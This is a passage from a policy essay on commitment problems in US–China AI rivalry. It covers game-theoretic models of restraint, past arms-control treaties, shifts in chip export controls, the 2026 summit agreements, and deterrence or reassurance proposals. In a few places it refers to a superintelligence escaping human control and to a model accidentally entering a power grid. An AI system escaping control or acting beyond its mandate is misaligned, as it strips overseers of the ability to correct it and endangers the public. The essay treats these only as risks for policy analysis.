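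Hatz cites one study that found the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Another also attributes the plan's failure to Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. The order of steps was therefore not the only obstacle, but it would have remained one even if the two governments had been on better terms. The same obstacle would arise in any AI deal that required the country behind to stop before the leader had given up its lead.

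### The arithmetic of keeping a promise

A commitment problem arises when two sides would gain from a promise but neither can trust the other to keep it later. Game theorists study it with a repeated game, in which two rivals face the same choice in every round, say once a year:

- If both hold back, each gets *R*, the reward for mutual restraint.
- If one cheats while the other holds back, the cheat gets *T*.
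- After that neither side trusts the other, both cheat, and each gets *P* in every later round.

A rival government values a payoff next year at *d* times the same payoff this year, where *d* is between 0 and 1. This weight is low if it is impatient or doubts that the relationship will last.

Holding back for ever is worth *R* + *dR* + *d*<sup>2</sup>*R* and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − *d*). Cheating at once is worth *T* + *dP*/(1 − *d*). Restraint holds if the first is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to:

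*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

Suppose *R* = 3 and *P* = 1. If *T* = 5, restraint requires a *d* of at least 2/4, or 0.5. If *T* = 20, it requires at least 17/19, or about 0.89. The more a rival can gain by cheating, the more it must care about the future to keep its promise.

This assumes that the other side notices the cheating within one round. If noticing takes *n* rounds, the cheating side gets *T* in each of them, and the condition becomes *d*<sup>*n*</sup> ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

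| Gain from cheating | Lowest *d* if the rival notices after 1 round | After 3 rounds | If the rival never notices, or can no longer respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| *T* = 5 | 0.50 | 0.79 | No *d* below 1 is enough |
| *T* = 20 | 0.89 | 0.96 | No *d* below 1 is enough |

The Soviet biological programme ran for about 15 years before Pasechnik confirmed it. With yearly rounds and a *T* of only 5, a government would have needed a *d* of about 0.95 to resist cheating that could go unconfirmed for that long.

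The model assumes that the two sides never cooperate again after one cheats. But the United States and Britain restored their nuclear cooperation after 12 years, and the test ban treaty came less than two years after the moratorium collapsed. A state that expects forgiveness has less to lose by cheating, so restraint requires an even higher *d*. The model also gives both sides the same payoffs. But Nixon thought biological weapons were worth little, so *T* was probably below *R* for his government, and restraint was the better choice whatever the Soviet Union did.

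### Promises that held

A list of broken promises alone would make states look less reliable than they are. Several important ones have mostly held:

| Promise | How others could check | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959: no military bases or nuclear explosions | Treaty members may inspect any station | No known serious breach |
| US–British Mutual Defence Agreement, 1958 | Regular exchanges between the two programmes | Still in force |
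| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Air samples, satellites and other instruments | The three original parties have tested only underground, though some tests leaked fallout |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968: most members forgo nuclear weapons | International inspectors visit declared nuclear sites | Most have complied; Iraq, Libya and North Korea cheated, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 |
| START I, 1991: cuts in long-range nuclear weapons | Satellites and inspections on site | Washington and Moscow met its limits by 2001, and it ran to its planned end in 2009 |

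None of these promises required the United States or the Soviet Union to give up a technology that its leaders thought would decide their rivalry. Neither badly needed a base in Antarctica. Under START each side kept thousands of warheads, so hiding a few dozen would have gained it little. In the model's terms, *T* was low, and inspections and instruments kept *n* low too.

Hatz reports an argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. On this argument, the United States and China are unlikely to agree on AI until they share an idea of what a stable balance would be. The superpowers could also accept the treaty more easily because it let them keep their own weapons.

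The table is biased because a promise seems to hold until somebody discovers a breach. In 1978, for example, the Biological Weapons Convention might have looked like a success.

### What a decisive lead in AI would change

A government that expected a rival could answer every advance in AI would see only a modest gain from cheating. But if the first country to build a superintelligence could disable its rival's weapons or outproduce everyone else, *T* would be far larger than for any weapon in the cases above.

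A decisive lead would also remove much of the threat of retaliation that deters cheating. Khrushchev had to consider what the United States would do after he resumed testing, and it responded within two weeks. A country whose rival could no longer respond would keep collecting *T*, as in the last column of the first table, where no concern for the future is enough to prevent cheating. Even before either side had such a lead, a government that expected the contest to end within a few years would have a low *d*, because few rounds would remain. If both sides knew which round was the last, neither would have a reason to hold back in that round, or therefore in the one before it, and so on back to the start.

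All this depends on whether the winner can control what it builds. If it cannot, as Tegmark argues, the actual value of *T* would be a loss, but leaders will act on the value they expect.

Verification shortens the time during which a cheat gains, though it can't make leaders more patient. If inspectors caught a violation after a tenth of a round, and the gain built up evenly until then, the lowest *d* for *T* = 20 would fall from 0.89 to about 0.33. Verification also lets an honest government show that it is complying, which Nixon could not do. But inspectors have to find a violation early enough for the other side to catch up or stop the project, and a week after a superintelligence is completed might be too late.

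Inspectors could watch for large AI training runs, which are hard to hide, much as instruments detect explosions in the atmosphere. A secret effort to develop a better training method would be harder to detect, because the method can fit in a few researchers' notes. Such an effort would be closer to Biopreparat, which worked behind an ordinary civilian front. Inspections also risk leaks. Hatz describes research on nuclear safety which found that the more complex a technology was, the more trust countries needed before they would share information about protecting it. AI inspections could face the same difficulty, since the governments that most needed them would trust each other least.

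## How these expectations shape competition between the United States and China

The United States and China have no AI inspections that both trust, so each government has to guess what the other will do. A government that expects its rival to continue developing AI has a reason to spare its own frontier developers any rule that would slow them down. If it expects the rival to stop, it can halt a project that alarms it with less risk of falling behind.

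### When stopping is worth it

A small model shows how much the guess can matter. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not measure anything real. A government must either stop private AI development at home or let it proceed, and its rival faces the same choice:

- *D* is the danger the government sees in private development at home.
- *L* is its loss if it alone stops.
- *G* is its gain if it alone proceeds.
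- *p* is the chance that the rival stops too.

If the government stops, it loses *L* whenever the rival carries on, so stopping is worth −(1 − *p*)*L*. If it proceeds, it gains *G* whenever the rival stops, but it faces the danger either way, so proceeding is worth *pG* − *D*. Stopping is better when:

*D* > *pG* + (1 − *p*)*L*

Suppose *L* = 10 and *G* = 4. A government that sees a 10 per cent chance of its rival stopping should stop only if it rates the danger above 9.4. At a 90 per cent chance, the threshold falls to 4.6. A government that rated the danger at 7 in both cases would halt its companies only in the second.

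The threshold falls because the government fears falling behind (*L*) more than it values getting ahead (*G*). If *G* were 15, the threshold would rise from 10.5 to 14.5 as the rival became more likely to stop, because the government would be tempted to carry on alone. Because of the commitment problem, it would then be dangerous to rely on even a sincere promise from the rival.

American officials talk as if both *L* and *G* were very large. President Trump told reporters on 20 November that "whoever wins SI wins", using the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. People who believe this would restrain their companies only if they saw an enormous danger, which fits the voluntary accord of September. But Trump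 has another reason to avoid restraint, which is not in the model. He said he was open to AI regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

The model also leaves out the options between stopping and proceeding. A government can inspect a company or forbid one kind of research and lose much less than *L*. The model treats *p* as fixed, although a visible halt in one country might persuade the other to follow or encourage it to race ahead. It omits the danger from the rival's own systems and the extra danger when both sides hurry. It also treats each government as having a single opinion, which the history of American chip controls contradicts.

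The answer changes if the first superintelligence escapes control whoever builds it, as in Max Tegmark's suicide race. A government then has little to lose from being second or to gain from being first. If *L* and *G* are both 1, the threshold is 1 at every value of *p*, and the government no longer needs to guess what its rival will do. But *D* also changes, because a second project at home adds little to the danger if the rival is going ahead and its system is almost certain to escape. The government still has no good reason to race, but halting its own project achieves little unless it can also get the rival to stop.

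### The reversals over chips

The US government uses export controls on chips to try to keep China behind in AI, which would also let the US be more cautious at home with less risk of losing its lead. It has changed its approach to these controls several times.

| Date | American decision | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First broad controls on advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them | Tighter |
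| 17 October 2023 | Controls extended to weaker chips and more countries | Tighter |
| 13 January 2025 | Diffusion rule, with licences for most of the world | Tighter on paper |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20, in effect a ban | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Commerce Department says it will not enforce the diffusion rule | Looser on paper |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales allowed in return for 15 per cent of the revenue | Looser |
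| December 2025–January 2026 | Licensed sales of the more powerful H200 | Looser |
| 16 November 2026 | Limits on renting chips in foreign data centres; diffusion rule formally withdrawn | Tighter |

The United States first changed its export rules in response to chips designed to get around them. After the 2022 rules, Nvidia stayed within the limits by designing chips for China that computed quickly but exchanged data with one another more slowly. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the Commerce Department replaced its test of data-exchange speed in 2023 with one based on performance density, or computing power relative to chip size. It also extended licensing to 43 countries because it suspected that some were passing chips on to China. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits.

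The diffusion rule came in President Biden's last week in office. It exempted close allies and small orders, such as those from universities, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). It would also have controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided". The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule but, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), formally withdrew it only in November 2026. Since companies never had to comply, the withdrawal is weak evidence about whether the United States keeps a settled policy. The H20 decisions are better evidence, because Nvidia had built that chip to comply with American rules, and within about four months the government blocked it and then allowed it again.

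Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Under a January 2026 rule, officials would review each licence application instead of refusing it by default, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The chips had to be tested in the United States, where they would incur a 25 per cent tariff, and Nvidia could ship to China no more than half the quantity it sold to American customers.

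The decision rested on a guess about how China would respond. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued that Chinese companies would put less effort into making their own hardware if they depended on American hardware, according to BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026). Critics worried that the chips would help Chinese developers catch up. Both Sacks and the critics assumed that China would want to buy the chips.

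Chinese companies wanted to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but their government restricted purchases. In early January 2026 it told technology companies to pause H200 orders, and within a week it told some of them to buy only when "necessary", without defining the term (The Decoder, *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026)). Reuters' sources said customs officers had received orders to keep the chips out (cited in Lilly, *China Allegedy Issues De Facto Ban On NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Imports*). In July an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026)).

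In August Beijing let in the first deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to ByteDance and Tencent. The American licences are thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. Nvidia had sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products in the previous quarter, but on 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason, according to Financial Express (2026), *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

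Chinese officials have not fully explained their reluctance. They may want to protect domestic chip makers or gain leverage in negotiations. They also had reason to expect another American reversal. A permission that Washington can quickly withdraw is less valuable to a company that needs a steady supply of imported chips to train its models. This undermines Sacks's argument, because a country that expects a supplier to cut it off has a strong reason not to depend on it.

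The rule of 16 November 2026 requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. Rented computing abroad could make up a quarter of China's AI capacity by the end of 2026, according to an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, cited in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the rule's limit in an official unit of chip performance, equivalent to roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is far fewer than a frontier training run needs. Chips already installed can need a new authorisation if the data centre later takes on Chinese customers. Advanced chips for anyone in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil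 now need a licence too.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The Commerce Department used to advise that renting out computing power did not count as an export, and it had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed it to act. The rule came days after Jensen Huang, the best-known opponent of chip controls, resigned from Nvidia amid scandal, which suggests that domestic politics also mattered. The rule is therefore weak evidence that Washington had changed its view of what China would do.

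China's commerce ministry said the next day that the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and promised countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The threat was credible because China dominates the supply of rare earths, metals that American arms and electronics makers need. In the November 2025 trade truce, China suspended new controls on these metals, and in return the United States delayed a rule against affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies (Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*). The truce runs until 10 January 2027.

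According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, one economist believes that Chinese officials blame the new curbs on divisions inside the Trump administration and see Trump as their best hope. If so, they are trying to predict which American officials will prevail. Congress made the satellite rules hard to change by writing them into law, but most chip rules come from the executive branch. A president can quickly relax them as a concession, but China can't count on that lasting because they can be tightened again just as quickly.

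### What the two presidents agreed in 2026

The two governments kept talking about AI during their dispute over chips. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The two countries would also set up a channel to notify each other of AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

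A channel for the two governments to report AI incidents to each other could be valuable if, say, an American company's model accidentally got into a Chinese power grid and Chinese officials took it for an attack. Both governments would need to agree in advance on what to report, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that they had not made clear which incidents would count. They would also have to admit embarrassing failures to a rival. A company might not tell its own government about an incident in time for officials to pass it on, so the channel also depends on domestic rules that require companies to report incidents promptly.

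Neither government agreed to slow down. The day after the summit, Trump said that the United States would not be putting on the brakes, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Before the meeting, Chinese state media and commentators had claimed that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, 2026). If a government expects its rival to read an offer of talks as weakness, it has a reason not to offer them.

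The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rule. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC the next day that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved" in military decisions made by AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. He called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But no written statement from the talks included the agreement, VOA reports. In the Chinese account, as summarized in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for cooperation against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

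| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, September | Established, next exchange by November | Agreed, next round in November |
| Incident channel, September | Agreed | Agreed |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both sides agreed to use it | China "respects the US side's wording" |
| Military decisions, November | Humans always involved, announced orally by Bessent | AI always under human control, with no military rule in the published summary |
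| Regulation, November | Trump says both leaders want "moderate regulations" | More communication and coordination on safety |

Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* describes a disagreement about the name. The disagreement has no practical importance in itself, but it is a reason for caution about Shenzhen, because the White House had already announced one agreement that Beijing declined to confirm. Xi may well have accepted the principle in conversation. His general statement about human control could cover military decisions, though "control" also has a political meaning in Chinese policy.

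A better-documented precedent dates from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put this in their written accounts, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Bessent's version covers far more military activity but is less definite. Neither government has said how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They also still have to decide what counts as a major action and how much human involvement is enough, since an officer who has four seconds to approve a machine's list of targets has little control over the decision.

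Both armed forces want to act faster than such a rule would allow. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, Frudd reports. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. He supports clear limits because commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's advice. The promise will be easy to keep in peacetime, when neither army gains much by removing people from decisions, but harder to keep in a war if the side that waits for human approval keeps losing.

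Bessent said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition over AI. The talks may have reduced the risk of some accidents, but they gave neither government much reason to raise its estimate of *p*.

### How state involvement looks from abroad

Each government's treatment of its own companies also changes what the other expects. In mid-2026 The Cairo Review published an argument that each country mistakes the other's steering of AI companies for militarisation. Chinese analysts saw the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic engineers at the National Security Agency, as proof that Washington would not let a company's values limit the state. American analysts often see China's party channels and state investments as effectively nationalisation. If each side then brings its own companies closer to the state, it confirms the other's belief.

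The essay predicts that takeovers could spread in this way. Beijing might seize a developer, for example, if it had evidence that American laboratories had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still relied on private firms whose interests differed from the state's. Washington might take firmer control after a Chinese breakthrough, or after learning that China had connected frontier models to its military systems. Either government could take over companies even if they had obeyed every order.

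Company leaders' statements can have a similar effect. Chinese officials who assume that American companies and their government work together may take an executive's comparison of AI to nuclear weapons as a description of American policy. The essay criticises Amodei for combining the case for safety with the case for keeping a lead over China, since a Chinese reader can then dismiss the safety argument as a cover for the competitive one. It contrasts him with Jensen Huang, who rejected the nuclear comparison and said he "doesn't advocate atomic bombs to anybody". Huang was also trying to sell chips to China, which gave him a reason to make AI sound harmless.

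The argument is plausible, but it relies heavily on unnamed analysts, whose opinions may not be those of Chinese leaders. Chinese observers also seem to have made the connection long before the recent disputes. When Google's DeepMind built AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power, according to research cited in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026). If Chinese officers saw even a commercial laboratory in London as an arm of the American state, the US government would not reassure them much by leaving its companies alone today. It could still alarm them further by putting the companies under military command, because they would find a confirmed link harder to ignore than a suspected one.

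American worries about China also have some basis. The Chinese Communist Party can appoint a director at ByteDance's main subsidiary and stop AI researchers from travelling, so a cautious American planner has to assume that it could direct a frontier AI project.

An essay in the Cairo Review favours a proposal by Chris Lehane of OpenAI for an American-led system of AI governance that could include China. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites. The essay concedes that this would be hard because any plan to share defensive AI tools with China would be "politically radioactive" in Washington.

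### A "Manhattan Project" for AI

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Under this plan, the executive branch would sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI the highest priority for scarce supplies.

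Despite its name, the programme would have left the companies in private hands, so it was closer to soft nationalisation than to the wartime project. Its supporters could argue that China was racing anyway and that only public money could pay for enough chips and electricity. If China were already racing, announcing a race would do little harm, because Chinese leaders would already expect one.

But the commission offered little evidence that China had a comparable project, and Beijing's public plans mostly concern the use of AI throughout the economy. An American crash programme could itself persuade Chinese leaders to start one. In the model with *L* = 10 and *G* = 4, if Chinese leaders thought there was an even chance that the United States would stop, they would halt their own work if they rated its danger above 7. If the announcement of an American programme cut that chance to 10 per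 cent, they would halt only if they rated the danger above 9.4.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project is also flawed because that project was secret and its main enemy was losing the war by the time the bomb was ready. Everyone would know about a publicly funded race to AGI from the first appropriation, and China would have years to respond.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a related objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the research group Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang later became Meta's chief AI officer. They argued that a government trying to build superintelligence first could not hide the enormous data centres it needed, and that its rivals would act before it finished.

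They called the result mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because both would be destroyed. If one state bids for dominance, its rivals sabotage the project. They might start with spying, go on to covert cyberattacks that ruin training runs, then openly attack the power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Since each state knows that the others can do this, it has less reason to seek dominance. The three thought that this already described the world in 2025. To keep the situation stable, they suggested that governments explain in advance what would provoke an attack and build large data centres far from cities.

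The threat would lower both *L* and *G* in the model. A government that stops would lose less because it could still disrupt its rival's project, and one that proceeds alone would expect to gain less because its project might be sabotaged. If sabotage worked half the time, *L* would fall from 10 to 5 and *G* from 4 to 2. At *p* = 0.1, the threshold for stopping would fall from 9.4 to 4.7. So the threat could make restraint more attractive even to governments that distrust each other completely. The calculation leaves out the cost of a war, which could be far larger than everything it includes.

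AI improves gradually, without a clear signal like the missile launch that radar can detect at the start of a nuclear attack. A government that attacked early might start a war over a project that would have failed, and one that waited for proof might be too late. Destroying the data centre might also leave the researchers' methods and copies of the weights intact. Peter Barnett's worry about training spread across many small sites also applies here.

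The threat may also be a bluff. Bombing a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be an act of war against a nuclear power, and the target might doubt that its rival would do it. Patell and Guest note that experts disagree widely about how likely preventive war over AI is, and place Hendrycks and his colleagues among those who think it most likely and Burdette and his colleagues among those who think it least likely. A defender of the strategy could reasonably reply that small, deniable acts of sabotage are far more credible than bombing and might be enough, but a delay of a few weeks won't deter a government that expects to win everything.

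Deterrence would also affect who controls the companies. No private firm can protect its buildings from a foreign air force or its networks from the full effort of a foreign intelligence service. If attacks became likely, the government would have to guard the data centres, vet the staff and perhaps move the work underground. Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted a secure national project for similar reasons. A strategy meant to stop states from racing could therefore push them to take over the companies. Their rivals might see the new defences as preparation for a bid for dominance.

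### Promising not to use a lead

Liam Patell and Oliver Guest share the fear of preventive war but propose reassurance. Their February 2026 paper concerns a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to prevail indefinitely in every kind of contest. They doubt that AI would necessarily give any country this advantage, because the country would have to make itself nearly safe from nuclear retaliation. But rivals might attack merely because they expected a country to gain it. Patell and Guest therefore suggest that the United States consider showing that it would not threaten other countries' survival even if it could.

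A rival has to believe three things before it fears for its survival: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, and that the United States would use it to destroy the rival. Suppose Chinese leaders put the chance of the first at 50 per cent, and the chance of each of the others at 50 per cent if the ones before it come true. They would then put the chance of all three at 12.5 per cent. If American reassurance lowered only the last figure, to 20 per cent, the total would fall to 5 per cent. That might be low enough to prevent a war, although China would still have doubts. The reassurance might also have to last only until China caught up.

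Patell and Guest describe two ways to make such a promise believable. In the first, a government accepts a disadvantage that it would not accept if it planned to break its word. For example, it might make the promise publicly, so that breaking it would damage its reputation. In the second, which they call a foreclosure guarantee, a government makes itself unable to attack the rival's survival, or able to do so only with great difficulty. Their proposals include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that define how a model should behave, and changing who in government may use the strongest systems and how. They also discuss technical mechanisms, such as systems that lose their abilities automatically, but call these particularly speculative.

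A government's promise to show restraint with powerful AI may be hard to trust for two reasons. First, the technology could change the balance of power so much that damage to a government's reputation that looks huge today would seem trivial. An aggressive government could pretend to be restrained until it had the advantage, then accept the damage. Second, intentions can change, because the people who made the promise may leave office or find that they like having so much power. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if they benefited.

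The chip controls make the second problem worse. Chinese officials have watched Washington change its rules on the H20 chip twice within months and tighten access days before a summit. Those were ordinary trade decisions with limited stakes. A promise about superintelligence would have to last through changes of president, and the temptation to break it would be far greater.

Patell and Guest answer the objection that reassurance is a concession to an adversary by arguing that it would serve the United States, which would suffer badly in a major war even if it won. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability, giving up some capacity to win a nuclear war. But their definition of restraint creates another difficulty, because a promise not to destroy China as a state would still leave the United States free to dictate China's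 trade or the future of Taiwan, and Chinese leaders might fight to prevent that too. A promise about American intentions also would not help if they feared an American AI system that nobody could control.

Restraint may also be hard to reconcile with how Washington has treated its companies. A model's instructions can reassure a foreign government only if that government believes American officials cannot order the developer to rewrite them. Anthropic's two limits did not protect foreign sovereignty, but they did rule out some military uses, and the Pentagon responded by excluding the company. A Chinese official who had followed that dispute would have little reason to trust a safeguard that depended on an American company's right to refuse.
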